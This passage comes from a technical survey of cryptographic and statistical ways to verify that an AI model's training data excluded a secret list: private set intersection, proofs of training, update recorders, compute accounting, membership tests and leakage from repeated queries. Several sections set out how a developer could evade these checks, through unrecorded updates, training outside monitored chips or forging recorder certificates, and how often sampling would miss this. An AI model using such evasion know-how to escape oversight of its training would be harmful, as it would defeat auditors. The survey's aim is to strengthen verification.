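3. For every key the company has published, the bank produces a proof that the key is or is not in its own set.
4. The auditor checks these proofs against the bank's commitment.

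Neither side has to send the other a queried record. The bank and the auditor see only keys for the company's samples, and the company receives only the commitment to the bank's set. But the bank and the auditor learn exactly which samples match, which is much more than a one-bit answer.

The bank's commitment is the original kind of zero-knowledge set, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian introduced. It relies on **Pedersen commitments**, which commit to a message m by computing gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public numbers and r is random. The committer can find a different message that gives the same value if it knows which power of g equals h, but not otherwise. For instance, in arithmetic modulo 23 with g = 2 and h = 8, h is g³. Both 2¹ × 8² and 2⁴ × 8¹ equal 128, which is 13 modulo 23, so the committer can present 13 as a commitment to either 1 or 4.

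The set is a tree with a place for every possible key, which is far too many to store. The bank builds only the branches that lead to its own records, using commitments it can't change. At the top of each empty branch, it puts a commitment that it can open to any value. When the company publishes a key that belongs in an empty branch, the bank fills in the path to that key's place, writes 0 there for "absent", and opens the commitment at the top to match. A proof that a key is present must use unchangeable commitments all the way down, so the bank can't invent a record in an empty branch. It also can't deny a record it has committed to.

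Sharma tested the method on credit card client data from a Taiwanese bank, with 4,096 records on each side. Between 5% and 100% of the company's samples came from the bank. The auditor identified all of these samples and no others. Nobody tried to forge a proof in the test, so it shows only that honest parties get the right answer. Protection against dishonest parties depends on the mathematical argument.

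The membership check adds about 20 kilobytes per sample and takes about 4.5 milliseconds for a sample that is in the bank's set. At those rates, a billion samples would require 20 terabytes and about 52 days of computation on one processor core. The samples are independent, so a thousand cores could do the work in little more than an hour. Checking an absent sample took about 11.5 milliseconds, so a clean corpus of a billion samples would take about 133 days on one core.

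As in PSI, hiding the list requires processing the whole corpus. The bank has to produce a proof for every item in the corpus, whereas the trainer in Meiklejohn and colleagues' system has to produce proofs only for the items on the list.

The method has a weakness that PSI was designed to avoid. The bank and the company must get the same key from the same record, so the key can't depend on anything secret or random. Anyone can therefore compute the key for a guessed record and look for it among the keys the company has published. Sharma considers this infeasible for records with many finely varying values, but a real concern when there are few possible values. Sharma suggests adding randomness to the commitments, but notes that the keys would stop matching if each side used its own randomness, so this remedy would need a different way of comparing records.

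Matching is also exact, so the check misses a record if the company changes one value or scales its numbers differently from the bank.

The thesis combines the membership check with a proof of training for linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models. The company commits to its table of data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership check. The protocol assumes that both commitments describe the same table but doesn't prove it, so a dishonest company could use a different dataset for each and pass both. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

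### Vouching for a list the developer cannot read

Committing to a list prevents later changes, but it doesn't show that the list was suitable. The auditor might have filled it with ordinary documents to learn about the corpus, or included a common licence text by mistake. The developer can't check for such problems without reading the list.

In a version of **authorised PSI** by Francesca Falzon and Evangelia Anna Markatou, which Sharma summarises, a trusted judge certifies one party's set before the comparison. The judge's digital signature then serves as that party's credential, so the judge doesn't have to take part in the comparison. The protocol withstands malicious behaviour by the party whose set was certified.

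In an exclusion check, the certified party would be the auditor, and the judge could be a government institute or a child-protection body. The judge would read the list, check that every item belongs to the agreed category and that none is a stock phrase, and sign it. The developer would learn only that the list has a valid signature. The developer would have to trust the judge less than the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues thought developers would resist, because the judge never sees the corpus. Existing lists work in much the same way. When LAION cleaned its dataset, it trusted two child-protection bodies to have judged the pictures behind the hashes.

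Authorised PSI as published still reveals the intersection, and it leaves no record that an outsider could check afterwards. In one variant, the judge sees only part of the list, which would suit an auditor who wants to show it to as few people as possible but would protect the developer poorly. If the judge inspects a random tenth of the list and the auditor has added 50 items to probe the corpus, the judge will see at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But if the auditor has added only one, the judge will miss it nine times out of ten, and one item is enough to test whether the corpus contains it.

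Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer studied the same problem for encrypted messaging in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). Some proposals would compare users' pictures with a secret list of hashes of known child-abuse images. Critics fear that a government could have other material added to the list. The researchers designed a way to prove to the public that outside groups have approved the list, without publishing it. They also designed a way to prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it.

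A developer in an exclusion check would need the proof of approval. Requiring approval from several bodies would also prevent any one of them from approving a bad list on its own. Proofs about particular items would be riskier for the auditor, because refusing to provide one would suggest that the item is on the list.

### Using the same data in training and audit

A signature on the list or a commitment to the corpus helps only if the check confirms that the data entered is the data that was signed or committed to. In a TEE, the program can hash the data again. In MPC, rehashing is slow because hash functions consist largely of steps that MPC handles inefficiently.

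Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present a framework called Arc that avoids the hashing. They designed it for models trained on secret data from several owners, such as banks that jointly build a credit-scoring model. An auditor may later want to investigate one of the model's decisions, and an owner could distort the result by entering different data from what it used in training. Arc prevents this with a **receipt**:

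1. Before training, each owner commits to its data. The computers that carry out the training check that the data entered matches the commitment.
2. After training, the computers commit to the finished model and sign all the commitments together. Each owner checks that its own commitment is among them and signs as well. The commitments and signatures make up the receipt.
3. When a client uses the model, the receipt grows to include commitments to the client's query and the model's answer.
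4. In an audit, everyone enters their data again. Arc compares it with the receipt and calculates the result only if everything matches. Otherwise it stops and identifies the party at fault.

Arc's audits can also identify a party that stops them partway, so a developer that stopped an exclusion check because it disliked the result couldn't blame a network failure.

To compare data with a commitment, Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. An owner with the values 3 and 5 commits to 3x + 5x². At the audit, the parties choose a random number, say 2, and evaluate the polynomial formed from the entered data at that number. The correct data gives 26. If the owner has changed the 5 to a 4, the result is 22, and the owner can't prove that the committed polynomial has this value at 2. Real systems choose the random number from a range so large that two different datasets would almost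 never agree by chance. Evaluating the polynomial in MPC takes little computation, since each party only adds and scales its own shares. A random mask hides the true value, which would otherwise reveal something about the data. The commitment stays the same size however much data it covers.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this method with hashing inside MPC and with separate Pedersen commitments to each value. The table gives the times for semi-honest parties on a fast local network:

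| Model | Training in MPC | Added by Arc's method | Added by hashing | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Small language model on reading-comprehension questions | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

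Keeping the inputs consistent therefore adds little to the total time. Training is the obstacle, because the language model took more than five days to train in MPC on just 2,500 samples. Arc also supports ordinary training outside MPC, but then it needs a separate proof that the training was correct.

The tests ran on three computers, using protocols that tolerate at most one corrupt computer. A developer and an auditor who trust nobody else would need a two-party protocol, which Lycklama and colleagues expect to be less efficient.

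Arc can in principle run any agreed calculation on the original training data, but Lycklama and colleagues did not implement an exclusion check. Their audits test whether a decision was robust or fair, and identify which training data influenced it and which features of the query mattered most. Only a client with a receipt for one of the model's answers can request an audit. The client must broadcast any extra audit settings to all the parties, so an auditor could not use those settings to enter a secret list.

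## Showing that the checked corpus is the one the model was trained on

A commitment stops a developer from changing its corpus after a certain date, but the developer can still train on a different corpus, or train on the committed one and then on other data. In both cases an exclusion check gives a correct result for the committed corpus, but that result doesn't show whether the model was trained on anything on the list. A protocol that withstands malicious parties doesn't solve this, because even a trusted referee couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on the set it handed over.

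The developer needs to prove that it trained the model on the committed corpus and on nothing else. The second part is harder, because one clear trace of a document can show that a model trained on it, but showing that it didn't requires a complete account of the training. Training consists of many **updates**. In each one, the program reads a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights. A batch for a large model can contain millions of tokens, so a single unrecorded update could cover a whole list of 100,000 items with 40 tokens each (4 million tokens).

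### Checking a transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a **transcript** of the training, containing the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false. The scheme assumes that the verifier may see all of this and will keep it secret, so it suits a trusted inspector better than a private check.

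The verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. Repeating all of it would be far too expensive. A government that did so would need as much computing power for its audits as every developer combined, as Choi and colleagues point out. They therefore repeat only a few segments and use a cheaper test on the rest, which relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

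M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen texts) − (loss on d),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.0 and the loss on d is 2.7, then M is 0.3. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, M was highest on average at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the text, and it faded later. If a transcript places a text in a segment where M doesn't jump, the developer probably skipped it. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training.

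Choi and colleagues' method is good at catching data that the developer claims to have used but didn't, but an exclusion check has to catch data that the developer used but left out of the transcript. *Training Witnesses* compared the two methods and found that Choi's rarely detected unreported data, because jumps in all the expected places don't rule out extra training in between. Choi and colleagues had themselves thought it nearly certain that any efficient check would miss a transcript that differed from the truth in only a few data points.

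They also noted that a developer who can choose the starting point can easily write a false transcript by claiming that training began with the finished weights. To prevent this, they propose that the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data.

### Recording every update

The system in *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, keeps a record while training is under way. A separate program, the recorder, runs next to the training program and does the following for each update:

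1. It takes fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data, and the optimizer state (running totals that help determine the size of each adjustment).
2. The training program carries out the update, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The recorder derives a random number from everything recorded so far, and this number decides whether to replay the update. The trainer can't predict the decision when it carries out the update.
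4. In a replay, the recorder restores the old state, runs the declared procedure on the declared data, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one with a hash, and retires the signing key.

The verifier later checks that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, that all the replays matched, and that the finished model is the one in the record.

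Recording all the weights every time would take too long, so the recorder multiplies them by a small fixed set of random numbers and hashes the results. Suppose a row of weights is (2, 5, 1) and the random numbers are (1, 3, −2). The result is 2 + 15 − 2 = 15. If a cheater changes only the 5 to a 4, the result drops to 12. To restore it to 15, the cheater must change another weight too, such as the 2 to a 5. With l such sets of random numbers, a change that leaves the results the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it affects.

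The fingerprint of the data includes a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is fixed in advance. Anyone with the certificate can hash a passage and check for a match, so an auditor could check its list without showing it to the developer. But the auditor could also test unlimited guesses about the corpus, the weakness of plain hashes that PSI removes. The lookup also finds only exact token matches.

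What the certificate can establish depends on what the verifier has access to:

| Verifier's access | Can confirm what the training data was | Can confirm that a test item was not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data | Yes | Yes |
| Finished model only | No | Yes |
| Developer's interface only | No | No |

The approach in the middle row comes closest to an exclusion check, but a closed developer would have to give the auditor, or a program both sides trust, access to the weights.

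The researchers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two GPUs, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This overhead is low enough for routine use, although the largest current models have hundreds of times as many weights.

The recorder is a weaker point. It runs on the trainer's own computers and holds secret keys, so the system disguises the recorder's code to stop the trainer from reading or altering it. The security proof assumes this protection holds. The system could instead produce a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly, but the researchers chose disguised code because it is faster. In their test, an AI agent, Kimi K3, failed to forge a certificate in eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The test is thin evidence, because a large developer with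 a reason to cheat would have specialists and far more time. PAL\*M, which attests to training inside protected hardware, relies on the chip instead of disguised code.

The certificate also does not cover the starting weights, although the verifier receives them. The researchers designed it this way so that the system would work for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If someone has already trained the starting weights on the list, a certificate for the later training will still be valid. An exclusion claim therefore needs either random starting weights or a certificate for every earlier stage.

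### What a 1% sample misses

In the performance tests, the recorder replayed 1% of the updates. If a developer uses undeclared data in k updates, and a replay always exposes the update it checks, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Updates with undeclared data | Probability of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 460 | 99% |

The researchers' proof guarantees at least a pg/N chance of catching each bad update, where p is the share of updates replayed, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change must alter to escape the fingerprint. Since g can't be larger than N, the guaranteed chance is at most p, which is 1% when 1% of updates are replayed. It can be much lower. If g were 21 and N were 2 billion, it would be only about 1 in 10 billion.

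That worst case requires a cheater to shape the change so that it escapes the fingerprint and to leave the optimizer state exactly as an honest update would. Ordinary training on extra data would normally disturb both the fingerprint and the optimizer state, so the table is a better guide to that case. The researchers also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt that meaningfully changed the model's output.

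They aimed to catch additions of data large enough to affect a model's behaviour. Detection was nearly certain for the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning a model (corrupting it through its training data). But a single undeclared update makes a strict exclusion claim false, even if the model learned nothing from it. To catch that update with 99% probability, the recorder would have to replay 99% of the training, which would nearly double the computation. To catch at least one of ten such updates with the same probability, it would have to replay about 37%.

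### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof covering every training update to show that the committed model resulted from running a stated procedure on the committed corpus. The proof would not reveal the data or the weights. The Delft thesis does this for linear and logistic regression, but neural networks require far more computation.

Liang and colleagues list the proving times of earlier systems. Kaizen, which proves complete updates of a neural network, needed 882 seconds for one update of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, a million updates would take 28 years. Proving is more practical for fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small set of added weights. VeriLoRA, for example, takes about 250 seconds per update for a 13-billion-weight language model, or about a month for 10,000 updates.

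Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), is much faster because it leaves out the updates and proves only how well the finished model scores on the auditor's text. The 131 seconds reported for a 13-billion-weight model is a sum of timings for separate operations, based partly on estimates and run on synthetic numbers, rather than the time for a complete proof. An auditor could use the system to measure how well the model predicts a passage from the list, since good predictions may indicate training on it, but the developer would see the passage.

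Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to reach the largest models by proving a random selection of operations. Their design has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one update and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
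3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between the computers.
4. The auditor picks updates and individual numbers within them. The developer reruns the calculations and proves that the results match both sets of hashes.

The researchers write that without the proof in step 2, the commitment would be "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". Step 3 includes the device because a developer that produced all the evidence itself could invent a consistent record of training that never happened.

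The headline figures are mostly projections:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Total slowdown for a 405-billion-weight model | about 2–10% | Projected |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Projected |

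Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines each adjustment, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated one, but Kaizen seems to have done so for ten million weights, so they presumably mean a proof in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Earlier systems use whole numbers instead. The design also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas many leading models use only a fraction of their weights at a time.

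Sampling limits this design too. Checking 4,605 random numbers in a result will almost certainly reveal an error that affects at least 1% of them, but the auditor can check only some of the updates, and an undeclared batch could be in any of the others. The proposal's own claims about data, that the share of documents flagged by a public classifier is below some threshold, also rely on a sample. If one document in 10 billion is on a list, a random sample of a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Running PSI on the whole committed dataset would avoid this second limit, but the auditor could still miss an undeclared batch.

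### Accounting for all computation

Another approach is to account for everything a developer's chips have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. For each piece of work, this processor signs a **receipt** that describes the inputs, the calculation and the result. The receipts could include hashes of the training data.

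An auditor could follow the receipts from the finished weights back to the random starting weights, collecting the hash of every batch on the way. If the chain is complete, no other data went into that model. The auditor could also add up all the receipts from a data centre. If the recorded work and idle time account for the centre's entire capacity, none was left for a hidden training run. Petrie and colleagues call this **compute accounting** and present it as a way to verify negative claims.

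Compute accounting would have to be very precise to rule out training on a short list. Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. A list of 100,000 items with 100 tokens each has 10 million tokens, so training a 13-billion-weight model on it once takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. One modern GPU can do that in about half an hour. Compute accounting is much better suited to ruling out a second large training run, which would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

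It also covers only training done inside the system. If the developer can copy the weights to ordinary chips, it can continue the training there without leaving a receipt. Petrie and colleagues suggest strict limits on which models may leave, but they are concerned that a model might exceed a limit on computing or ability, and they expect outside training to add only modestly to either. Half an hour of outside training on listed material is enough to make an exclusion claim false. Petrie and colleagues describe their mechanisms as rough sketches and say they are not sure that all of them are feasible.

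### Evidence from the model alone

All these methods require the developer's cooperation during training. If a model already exists, an auditor could try to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on the list. This is called **membership inference**, and it usually relies on models predicting text better if they were trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such tests can't give reliable evidence about large commercial models. If a newspaper finds that a model predicts one of its articles suspiciously well, it can prove that the model trained on the article only by showing that a model that hadn't would rarely do so. To measure this false-positive rate, the newspaper would have to train many similar models without the article. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure,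 and couldn't afford to repeat the training even if they did.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate by other means, and Zhang and colleagues reject each of them. One method uses articles published after the model was trained, but these mention new people and events, so the test may be detecting their date. Another compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. This avoids the date problem, but other people quote and discuss an article once it is published, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

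One way to test whether a model was trained on an article is for the publisher to add a random nine-digit number to it before release. If the model ranks that number among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possibilities, for example, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Because the publisher drew the number at random, nobody needs to retrain the model to work out this chance. However, a model that doesn't rank the number highly may still have trained on the article.

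The argument is about proving that a model trained on something. An exclusion check needs the opposite error rate, the probability that a model trained on the list will look clean. This is just as hard to measure, and the auditor would also have to train large models on the material it wants to exclude.

### A statistical test for absence

The usual tests look for evidence that a model was trained on a dataset, and failing to find it doesn't prove the dataset was absent. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried one such test on a model they had trained on five datasets, and it detected only two of them.

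Their own test, PRISM, looks for positive evidence that a model was not trained on a dataset. It compares how difficult the same documents are for different models. The order of difficulty tends to be similar across models that were not trained on the documents, and training on them changes that order. For a set of Wikipedia articles, two models from the Pythia family had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. After one of them was trained on the articles, the correlation fell to 0.25.

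To test a target model, the auditor does the following:

1. It chooses a reference model that can't have seen the dataset, for example because the model is older.
2. It trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset and, at the same time, trains the copy to imitate the target. The copy approximates the target as it would be if it had seen the data.
3. It has all three models score each document by how poorly they predict its least predictable tokens, and ranks the documents by score.
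4. It calculates Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(copy, target), where ρ is the correlation between two rankings.

If Δ is clearly positive, the target behaves more like a model that hasn't seen the data. To check whether it is, the auditor draws 10,000 random samples of the documents and calculates Δ for each. The p-value is roughly the share of samples in which Δ is zero or negative, and the model passes the test if the p-value is below 0.05.

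Shetty and colleagues tried this on eight datasets. Four Pythia models that had not trained on them passed every time, with p-values of at most 0.0002. A fifth model, with 410 million weights, had trained on parts of all eight datasets and never passed. When the researchers tested this fifth model on parts they had held back from its training, PRISM correctly cleared it for seven datasets and was inconclusive for the eighth.

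The results are much worse with a less suitable reference model. These are the p-values for four datasets that the model did train on:

| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv papers | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 160 million weights | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 1 billion weights | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

PRISM wrongly cleared the model for three of the four datasets when it used either of the smaller reference models. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the reference model needs enough capacity. But an auditor testing a real model wouldn't know the right answer and couldn't tell that the reference model was too small.

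The p-value doesn't show this either. It measures how much Δ depends on the choice of documents for one target, not how often the test would clear models trained on the list. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore applies in reverse. All the evidence on wrongly cleared models comes from one small model, so PRISM's reliability for commercial models is unknown.

PRISM also assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so a developer that used three documents from a list of 500 could easily pass. The test becomes less stable with fewer than about 150 documents. It also requires the probabilities the target assigns to possible next tokens, which only some commercial interfaces provide. Whoever runs the target also sees the documents, so keeping the list secret would require an arrangement like the Gemini pilot's. PRISM could support a claim that a developer didn't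 use an entire collection, but it can't replace a record of the training.

### After pretraining

Developers train language models in stages, usually starting with **pretraining** on a very large corpus, followed by fine-tuning on smaller, selected datasets. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. A check on the pretraining corpus can't show that the later stages excluded the secret list, and a short list would fit easily into any of them.

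Fine-tuning datasets are fairly easy to include, because the developer can commit to them as it does to the corpus, and they are small enough for more thorough checks. Reinforcement learning is harder to include because the model produces much of its own training text, so the developer can commit in advance only to the tasks and the scoring method. If the list consists of held-out test questions, the auditor should look for them in those tasks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The recorder in *Training Witnesses* can in principle handle any fixed update procedure, but the published tests cover only ordinary training on text.

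**Synthetic data**, text written by another model, can bring in listed material indirectly. If that model trained on a listed document, it may repeat the content in different words, which a string-matching rule will miss. A complete check would also have to cover that model's training data, and the data of any model that wrote text for it. Petrie and colleagues recognise a related gap in their accounting, because a developer could pass off the results of unrecorded computation as training data. They think the problem is probably solvable.

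Developers can also combine the weights of several finished models into a new one. The new model has no training run of its own, so each of the original models would need a record.

Even a complete record describes only one set of weights, and the developer may offer the public a different model. An auditor who has the public model's weights can compare them with the record, but one who can only send questions through the developer's interface cannot. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the model the developer committed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove this for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for every answer but fast enough for spot checks.

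## What the answer itself gives away, and what follows a match

Even a correct check on the right data discloses its answer. A secure protocol hides everything except the output, and its security proof does not cover what a party can infer from that output. Falzon and Tang (2025), in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, point out that cryptographers have traditionally left the output out of their security models. Zinkus, Cao and Green (2023), in *McFIL*, call what correct answers disclose **functionality-inherent leakage** and note that it can reveal an entire secret without contradicting any security proof.

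### How much a few bits can tell

If the list has only one item, the check reveals whether the corpus contains that item, which the developer may want to keep private if the item is a newspaper article. Likewise, a developer that enters a corpus of one document learns whether that document is on the list.

Zinkus and colleagues analyse the smallest function of this kind. Each party enters 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both entered 1. A party that enters 0 always gets 0 and learns nothing, while a party that enters 1 learns the other's bit. The protocol is equally secure in both cases, so what a party learns depends entirely on what it enters.

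The yes-or-no answers from k runs can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so they carry at most k bits of information. Suppose an auditor knows that a corpus contains exactly one of 100,000 items. Well-chosen lists could identify it in 17 runs, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, but testing the items one by one would take about 50,000 runs on average. If the corpus could contain any combination of the items, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and the auditor might need 100,000 runs to be certain.

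A yes-or-no answer reveals a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An auditor who was already 99% sure that the corpus was clean learns only about 0.08 bits on average. The number and choice of questions therefore matter more than how much each answer reveals. In the millionaires' problem, each comparison reveals one bit, but Zinkus and colleagues show that 32 comparisons can reveal a fortune stored as a 32-bit number, which has over four billion possible values. Given only a description of the function, their software worked out which comparisons to make.

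### Why cryptography is needed to reveal only one bit

The limit of k bits assumes that each run reveals nothing but its answer. In *Approximate Privacy*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2010) studied how much two parties reveal beyond the answer if they work it out through open messages. Their disjointness problem, in which each party holds some of k possible items, is the same function as the exclusion check.

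The **privacy approximation ratio** measures how much the messages reveal beyond the answer. For a given pair of sets, it is the number of pairs that would give the same answer divided by the number that would also produce the same messages. A ratio of 1 means that the messages reveal only the answer.

With one possible item, there are four cases: neither party has it, only the developer does, only the auditor does, or both do. Three of these give the answer "nothing in common", so a perfect protocol that gave this answer would leave an observer with three possibilities. If instead the developer says whether it has the item, and the auditor replies only if the developer says yes, the observer also learns whether the developer has it.

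| Who has the item | Possibilities left by the answer | Possibilities left by the messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only the auditor | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only the developer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 1.75. For k items, the three protocols that Feigenbaum and colleagues examined all have an average ratio of

2ᵏ − 1 + (3/4)ᵏ,

and they prove that no protocol of this type can have a ratio below (3/2)ᵏ. With only ten possible items, these values are about 1,023 and 58.

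The proof concerns what an outside observer learns when all pairs of sets are equally likely and the messages involve no randomness. Feigenbaum and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio must grow exponentially for what the parties learn about each other. The ratio did grow exponentially in all three protocols, though in one of them the two parties' losses were similar in size.

This result doesn't apply to PSI and MPC, because they make the messages unreadable to anyone who can't solve a hard mathematical problem. It therefore doesn't rule out an exclusion check that reveals only one bit, but it shows how much of the check's privacy depends on the cryptography, or on protected hardware used in its place.

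### What repeated answers have revealed

Most published studies of repeated runs concern PSI protocols that reveal a count or a sum. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of what an attacker can infer from intersection sizes. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, the attack identified an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as a method that ignored which people were more likely to be infected. An auditor might have similar background knowledge, for example about which websites developers usually copy.

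*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) covers attackers who are allowed only a few runs. In an example with eight people and two runs, the attacker could establish the status of 0.57 people on average, and choosing the questions better raised this to 0.93.

Falzon and Tang showed that even an analyst who follows the protocol and asks ordinary statistical questions can gradually reconstruct the other party's data. They attacked the general form of Private Join and Compute, which multiplies the two parties' values for each shared record and reveals the sum of the products. In one test, where 10 of 1,000 candidate records were in the other party's database, 133 runs were enough to recover those 10 records' values exactly, even with a little noise in every answer.

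These figures don't apply directly to an exclusion check. A count between 0 and 100,000 can reveal almost 17 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one, so an attacker who gets only yes or no would generally need more runs.

The developer can also learn about the list, sometimes without trying. Suppose a corpus passes a check, the developer adds a million documents for its next model, and the enlarged corpus fails against the same list. The developer then knows that one of the new documents matches, and about 20 more runs on parts of the addition could find it. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (Boyd, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same problem. The system tells people whether the details they have shared online fit fewer than a set number of people in a database. Each answer is a single bit, but the database changes over time, so a series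 of answers can reveal more than any one of them. The paper's security definition counts the whole series as disclosed and guarantees only that nothing else leaks.

One remedy is to give the answer only to the auditor. This works only if the auditor's reaction doesn't reveal it, which is unlikely if the auditor is a regulator that has to approve the model.

Rechecking only the documents that have changed saves computation but can disclose more. Alborch, Chauvier and colleagues found in *Updatable Private Set Intersection and Beyond* that many protocols for changing sets reveal the size of each update. For example, a party that deletes a shared item can tell that the other party still has it, because the other party's set hasn't changed size.

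### What the sizes of the sets disclose

Protocols commonly reveal how many items each party entered. D'Arco, Gonzalez Vasco and colleagues (2015) note in *Size-Hiding in Private Set Intersection* that researchers often accept this. In an exclusion check, the size of the corpus may be a trade secret, and a list that grows between two runs shows that the auditor has identified new material.

*(If) Size Matters* (Ateniese, De Cristofaro and Tsudik, 2010) proposed hiding the size of a party's set. The usual objection is that a party whose set size is hidden could enter every possible item and learn the other's whole set. *Bounded Size-Hiding Private Set Intersection* (Bradley, Faber and Tsudik, 2016) therefore lets one party hide its size while the other sets a maximum. Its protocol's running time grows roughly with the square of the set's size, which may be acceptable for a list but not for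 a corpus. Entering every possible item is much less dangerous when the answer is one bit, because it would reveal only that the two sets have something in common.

A simpler method is **padding** the set with dummy items until it reaches an agreed size. Padding a list of 60,000 items to 100,000 with random strings takes little extra work and creates no matches, but padding a corpus to twice its size roughly doubles the computation.

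### Limiting what the answers disclose

The most direct protection is to limit the number of runs. Jiang and colleagues mention a system that allows 15 queries a day, but that still adds up to 5,475 answers a year. A limit on the total is stronger. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* says that the service, which lets advertisers analyse data about Google's users, limits the total number of times an advertiser can access a given piece of data. If a developer permits ten one-bit checks of a corpus, the auditor can learn at most ten bits.

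Ten bits can still answer ten sensitive yes-or-no questions. The limit on runs also restricts honest use, because every new version of the corpus and every recheck after a correction uses up a run. The limit has to apply to all auditors combined, since a party may unknowingly deal with several attackers who share what they learn, as Zinkus and colleagues warn.

Minimum sizes are meant to prevent questions about individuals. Ads Data Hub withholds results that cover too few people, with a minimum of about 10, 20 or 50 depending on the data and the privacy settings. A minimum list size would rule out one-item lists, but an auditor could pad a short list with random strings. The developer can't read the list, so the minimum gives little protection unless someone trustworthy has certified the contents. It would also exclude auditors whose real lists are short. A minimum number of matches would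 be worse, because it would hide the single match the check is supposed to find.

Comparing the answers for two long lists that differ in one item can also reveal whether the corpus contains that item. Ads Data Hub has a "difference check" that compares results to prevent this kind of inference, but Google describes it as a legacy option that often removes a lot of data unpredictably. According to Google's *Privacy checks*, a change in the underlying data between two queries can trigger the check. In an exclusion check, a similar rule could prevent an auditor from rechecking a corpus after adding one newly discovered hazard to the list.

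### Why noise suits counts better

**Differential privacy** limits leakage by adding random noise to answers. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) defines it as a guarantee that an output is about as likely with a particular person's record in the data as without it. In the simplest form of the guarantee, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

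Differential privacy limits how much one document can change the probability of any answer, but an exclusion check has to change its answer when one listed document is added to a clean corpus. With ε = 1, one document can change the probability by a factor of at most about 2.7. A check that passes clean corpora 99% of the time must therefore pass a corpus with one listed document at least 36% of the time. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the check would need a factor of 99, which offers very little privacy.

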